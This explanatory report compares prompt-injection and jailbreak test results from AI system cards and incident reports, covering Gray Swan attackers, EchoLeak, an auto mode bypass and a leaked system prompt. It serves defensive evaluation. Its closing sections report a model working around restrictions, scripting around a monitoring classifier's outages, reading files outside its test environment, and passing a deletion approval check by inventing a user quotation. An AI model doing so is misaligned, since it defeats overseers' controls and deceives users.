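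Rewriting and ranking by models do apply to permitted documents. Tests of these methods show only an attack success rate, such as 14% for one model, one set of questions and one kind of planted text, and the rate may rise when any of these changes. A stronger claim requires a method with a certificate, such as RobustRAG.

Access rules have drawbacks that an attack success rate does not measure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also measuring wrongful denials, delay and the burden on users, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria. An example of a wrongful denial is that, if nobody has labelled a contract, the office assistant might not find it for an employee who is entitled to read it.

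## Reports from systems in use

Most of the results so far come from systems that researchers built or configured for a test. Products combine several defences and handle real mail, files and money. Evidence of how well they resist attacks comes from developers' published tests of their own products and from incident reports. Developers choose which tests to run and which figures to publish. Incident reports describe weaknesses in defences that were already in use, but only those that somebody noticed. Nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed, so these reports cannot be used to calculate an attack success rate.

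### Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives prompt injection results with and without the safeguards the company adds around the model. One safeguard, which Anthropic calls probes, is a form of content filtering that inspects tool results before the model acts on them and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode combines the probes with a form of response monitoring, a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call.

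Three of the four tests below used Shade, an attack program from the security company Gray Swan that improves its injections through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks for the browser test. In the computer-use test, the model operates a computer through its screen, as a person would. The added safeguard was auto mode in the browser test and the probes alone in the others.

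| Test | Attempts allowed | Successful attempts, without and with the safeguard | Scenarios hijacked at least once, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31, 18 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38, 36 |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2, 2 |
| Browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%, 0% | 10, 0 |

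The probes blocked more than three quarters of the stronger coding attacker's otherwise successful attempts, but fully protected only two of the 38 scenarios. They would help a lot against an outsider who sends one email, but very little against one who can send 200.

The zero in the browser test comes from attacks that red-teamers developed against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. Anthropic replayed them against the newer models, and nobody revised them to get past auto mode. The 2.64% was measured without the probes, a set-up that customers never use because Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs them.

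### A stronger attacker in the same scenarios

Gray Swan trained the second coding attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The scenarios and the number of attempts stayed the same, so the two coding tests come close to isolating the effect of the attacker. The table shows the share of successful attempts against four Claude models, all with extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
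|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 went from second best to worst without probes, and the success rate against it rose 34-fold. From the first test alone, a developer could have concluded that its coding agent with probes was nearly immune, with an attack success rate of 0.39%. The probes prevented about four fifths of the stronger attacker's successes on Opus 5 but only about a fifth on Sonnet 5.

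Anthropic considers these conditions favourable to the attacker, who trained on the same scenarios used for scoring. A real attacker usually does not know the details of the target system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points apply to an outsider who emails the office assistant, but less so when the target is a widely sold product, because the attacker can practise on it first.

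Gray Swan trained the older attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the latest ones. It had adapted to the scenarios but not to Fable 5.1, so its 9.26% may be lower than an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 would achieve.

### A safeguard that made hijacking easier

Fable 5.1 also has classifiers meant to stop users from misusing it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. When a classifier blocks a request, the software can pass it to an earlier model instead of refusing. This makes false positives less harmful, because users whose harmless requests were blocked still get an answer.

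But in the coding tests, the cyber classifier often sent the agent's work to Claude Opus 4.8, which was easier to hijack. With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses in Fable 5.1's test. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were on those requests, and none were on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered.

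These zeros may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifier did not divide the requests at random and may have sent the more dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. Testing Fable 5.1 on all the requests with the classifier off would settle this. Either way, customers get the combined system, so the practical problem remains. A defence against jailbreaks can therefore weaken a product's resistance to prompt injection, and a table that rates each defence separately cannot show this.

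The problem did not show up in a fixed benchmark, where attacks succeeded on 0.06% of the requests that the older models handled and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 handled.

### Comparing companies on one benchmark

System cards from different companies rarely allow a fair comparison, because each company uses its own tests. The exception in Anthropic's card is a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK and US government institutes and several developers. It contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 injections from public contests, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. The table gives the probability that at least one attempt succeeds:

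| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the other companies' models | – | – | 9.2% |

Most of the other companies' models were between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. Gray Swan tested Claude without the injection probes, while the other companies' public services may have included extra safeguards, so the set-up did not obviously favour Anthropic. The card leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but every model in it faced attacks written for other models.

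The ranking is useful for a buyer choosing between models, but the absolute rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. In this benchmark's coding scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success against Fable 5.1, whereas Gray Swan's trained attacker hijacked it in 38 of 40 coding scenarios. The trained attacker faced different scenarios and had 200 attempts, which explains part of the gap, but attacks made for the test probably explain much of it.

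Outside evidence partly supports the claim that Anthropic's models have improved. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's small model. Damianakis and Psounis tested that model independently and also found it hard to hijack.

### Seven months of published results

Anthropic has published injection rates by number of attempts since at least February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported the results. In computer use, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These figures equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in the September test, so the scenarios may be the same. On that assumption, the company's record with extended reasoning is:

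| Model | Scenarios hijacked within 200 attempts, without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Fable 5 | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The fall from 11 to 2 is too large to be chance, but the difference between the last two models could easily be. The improvement seems to have come from the models rather than the added safeguards, which stopped attacks in three scenarios in February and none in September. But the attack program may also have changed, and an attacker trained on older models could be less effective against newer ones.

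In coding, by contrast, the reported success rate of attacks rose. In February, none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded, even without safeguards. By September, the stronger attacker was succeeding in more than half its attempts on Fable 5.1. The old test could not show any improvement beyond zero, and Anthropic had since adopted a much harder one, so the increase does not mean that its models got worse at resisting injections.

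Errors can also make results harder to compare across cards. Gray Swan found that some Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used extended reasoning. The September card corrects this, but anyone using those rows from an earlier card would be comparing the wrong settings.

Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document.

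### Failures outside the developer's tests

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, the classifier replaces requests for human approval. The company had hired Trajectory Labs to test the agent with Opus 5 in 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) then built an attack for this set-up, described in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. The attack started from an ordinary request to summarise a website and got the agent to run the attacker's code in 60 to 80% of a small number of trials.

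Both results can be correct, because the 720 failures are evidence only about those 72 scenarios. The researcher recommends running the agent in an isolated environment and watching what it does, whether or not auto mode is on.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, more closely resembled the office assistant's situation. Copilot can read a company's mail and files. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed that an outsider's email could make Copilot pass internal data to the sender without the employee clicking on anything. Three defences should have prevented this, but a classifier for injections missed the message, a filter that removes outside links from answers missed some links, and the browser's list of permitted sites included Microsoft services that could relay the data.

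Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers about five months after Aim reported it in January, and said no customers had been affected. Access rights could not have stopped the leak, because Copilot was reading documents the employee was allowed to open. The gaps in the link filter and the list of permitted sites were in ordinary program code, so they were easier to close permanently than the gaps in the classifier.

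### Jailbreaks and system prompts in public products

System cards also describe how models handle harmful requests. With no added safeguards, the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code, so about one in ten needed no jailbreak. It helped with 98.4% of legitimate security tasks. Each figure comes from 61 prompts, with each prompt sent ten times. On Anthropic's public chat site, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. This is one of the few reports of prompt guidelines helping in a real product, but it covers requests that Anthropic chose, not attackers who adapt.

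Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on its own scale, for either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. It set both models' cyber classifiers cautiously and accepts that they will block some harmless work. Fable 5.1's classifiers block less harmless work than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's. Developers can also reduce the disruption from false positives by vetting customers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards.

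System prompts seem to have had less protection. Within hours of Fable 5.1's release, a well-known jailbreaker published what he described as its complete system prompt, according to 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026), a Chinese news report. His text had more than 275,000 characters, about ten times the length of the version Anthropic publishes. Outsiders cannot check how much of it is accurate without the original.

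### How quickly developers notice and repair

Fable 5 gives one measure of how long a repair takes. Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model was available again by 1 July. In over 99% of cases, a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted the directive.

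That is 19 days, compared with about five months for EchoLeak. The two intervals aren't equivalent, because Copilot stayed in service throughout. Anthropic had withdrawn its model, so nobody could use the jailbreak on it in the meantime. Because a government order caused the suspension, the 19 days may include more than engineering work. The 99% figure applies only to the known technique.

Monitoring can also lead to account bans. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations. The attackers got past the model's refusals partly by pretending to do legitimate security testing. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them, but the group had already broken into a few of its targets.

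Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found that the model worked around a restriction to finish a task, with no attacker involved, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. This figure excludes any cases the monitoring missed. Auto mode blocked at least two of the commands that the system card describes. But during an outage of auto mode's classifier, a near-final version of the model wrote a script to get around future outages.

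Searching old records can reveal earlier failures. One of Anthropic's outside testers caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its test environment, then investigated and found that Fable 5 had used the same weakness. A company that finds an injected email in its assistant's logs should search for earlier ones.

### Official advice and the case for layers

In his post comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. He advises them to limit what a successful injection can do by using ordinary code to block the model's access to sensitive tools while it handles untrusted text. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since they may be an attacker's first attempts. He suggests that a language model may be unsuitable if a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

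OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications and considers it unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. It recommends giving the model only the access it needs, filtering inputs and outputs, and requiring human approval for risky actions. In its 2026 list for agents, OWASP ranks attackers redirecting an agent's goals as the top risk and advises giving agents no more autonomy than their tasks require.

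Some developers are more optimistic about combining defences. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who wrote that the success rate of injections "drops to ~0" when a well-trained model is combined with probes and auto mode. The probes check what comes in and auto mode's classifier checks what the agent is about to do, so an attack has to get past both. The browser results support his claim, but only for replayed attacks.

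Suppose the office assistant receives 50 emails a year that contain injections, each from someone who tries once. At Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1% on the shared benchmark, the company would expect one success in 20 years. At the 12.80% that the trained attacker achieved against the probes, it would expect about six a year. The lower rate is closer to the truth for senders who copy known attacks, and the higher rate for a well-equipped attacker who has practised on the same kind of system.

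Layered defences may be adequate for an assistant that summarises mail and drafts replies for an employee to read, since most attackers are not so well prepared and a bad draft does little harm. An assistant that can send contracts or pay invoices also needs limits on its actions, because even one successful attack a year could be too many.

Human approval is one such limit, but the software has to obtain it directly from the person. In one case from Anthropic's internal monitoring, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 passed the check by supplying a quotation the user had never written.
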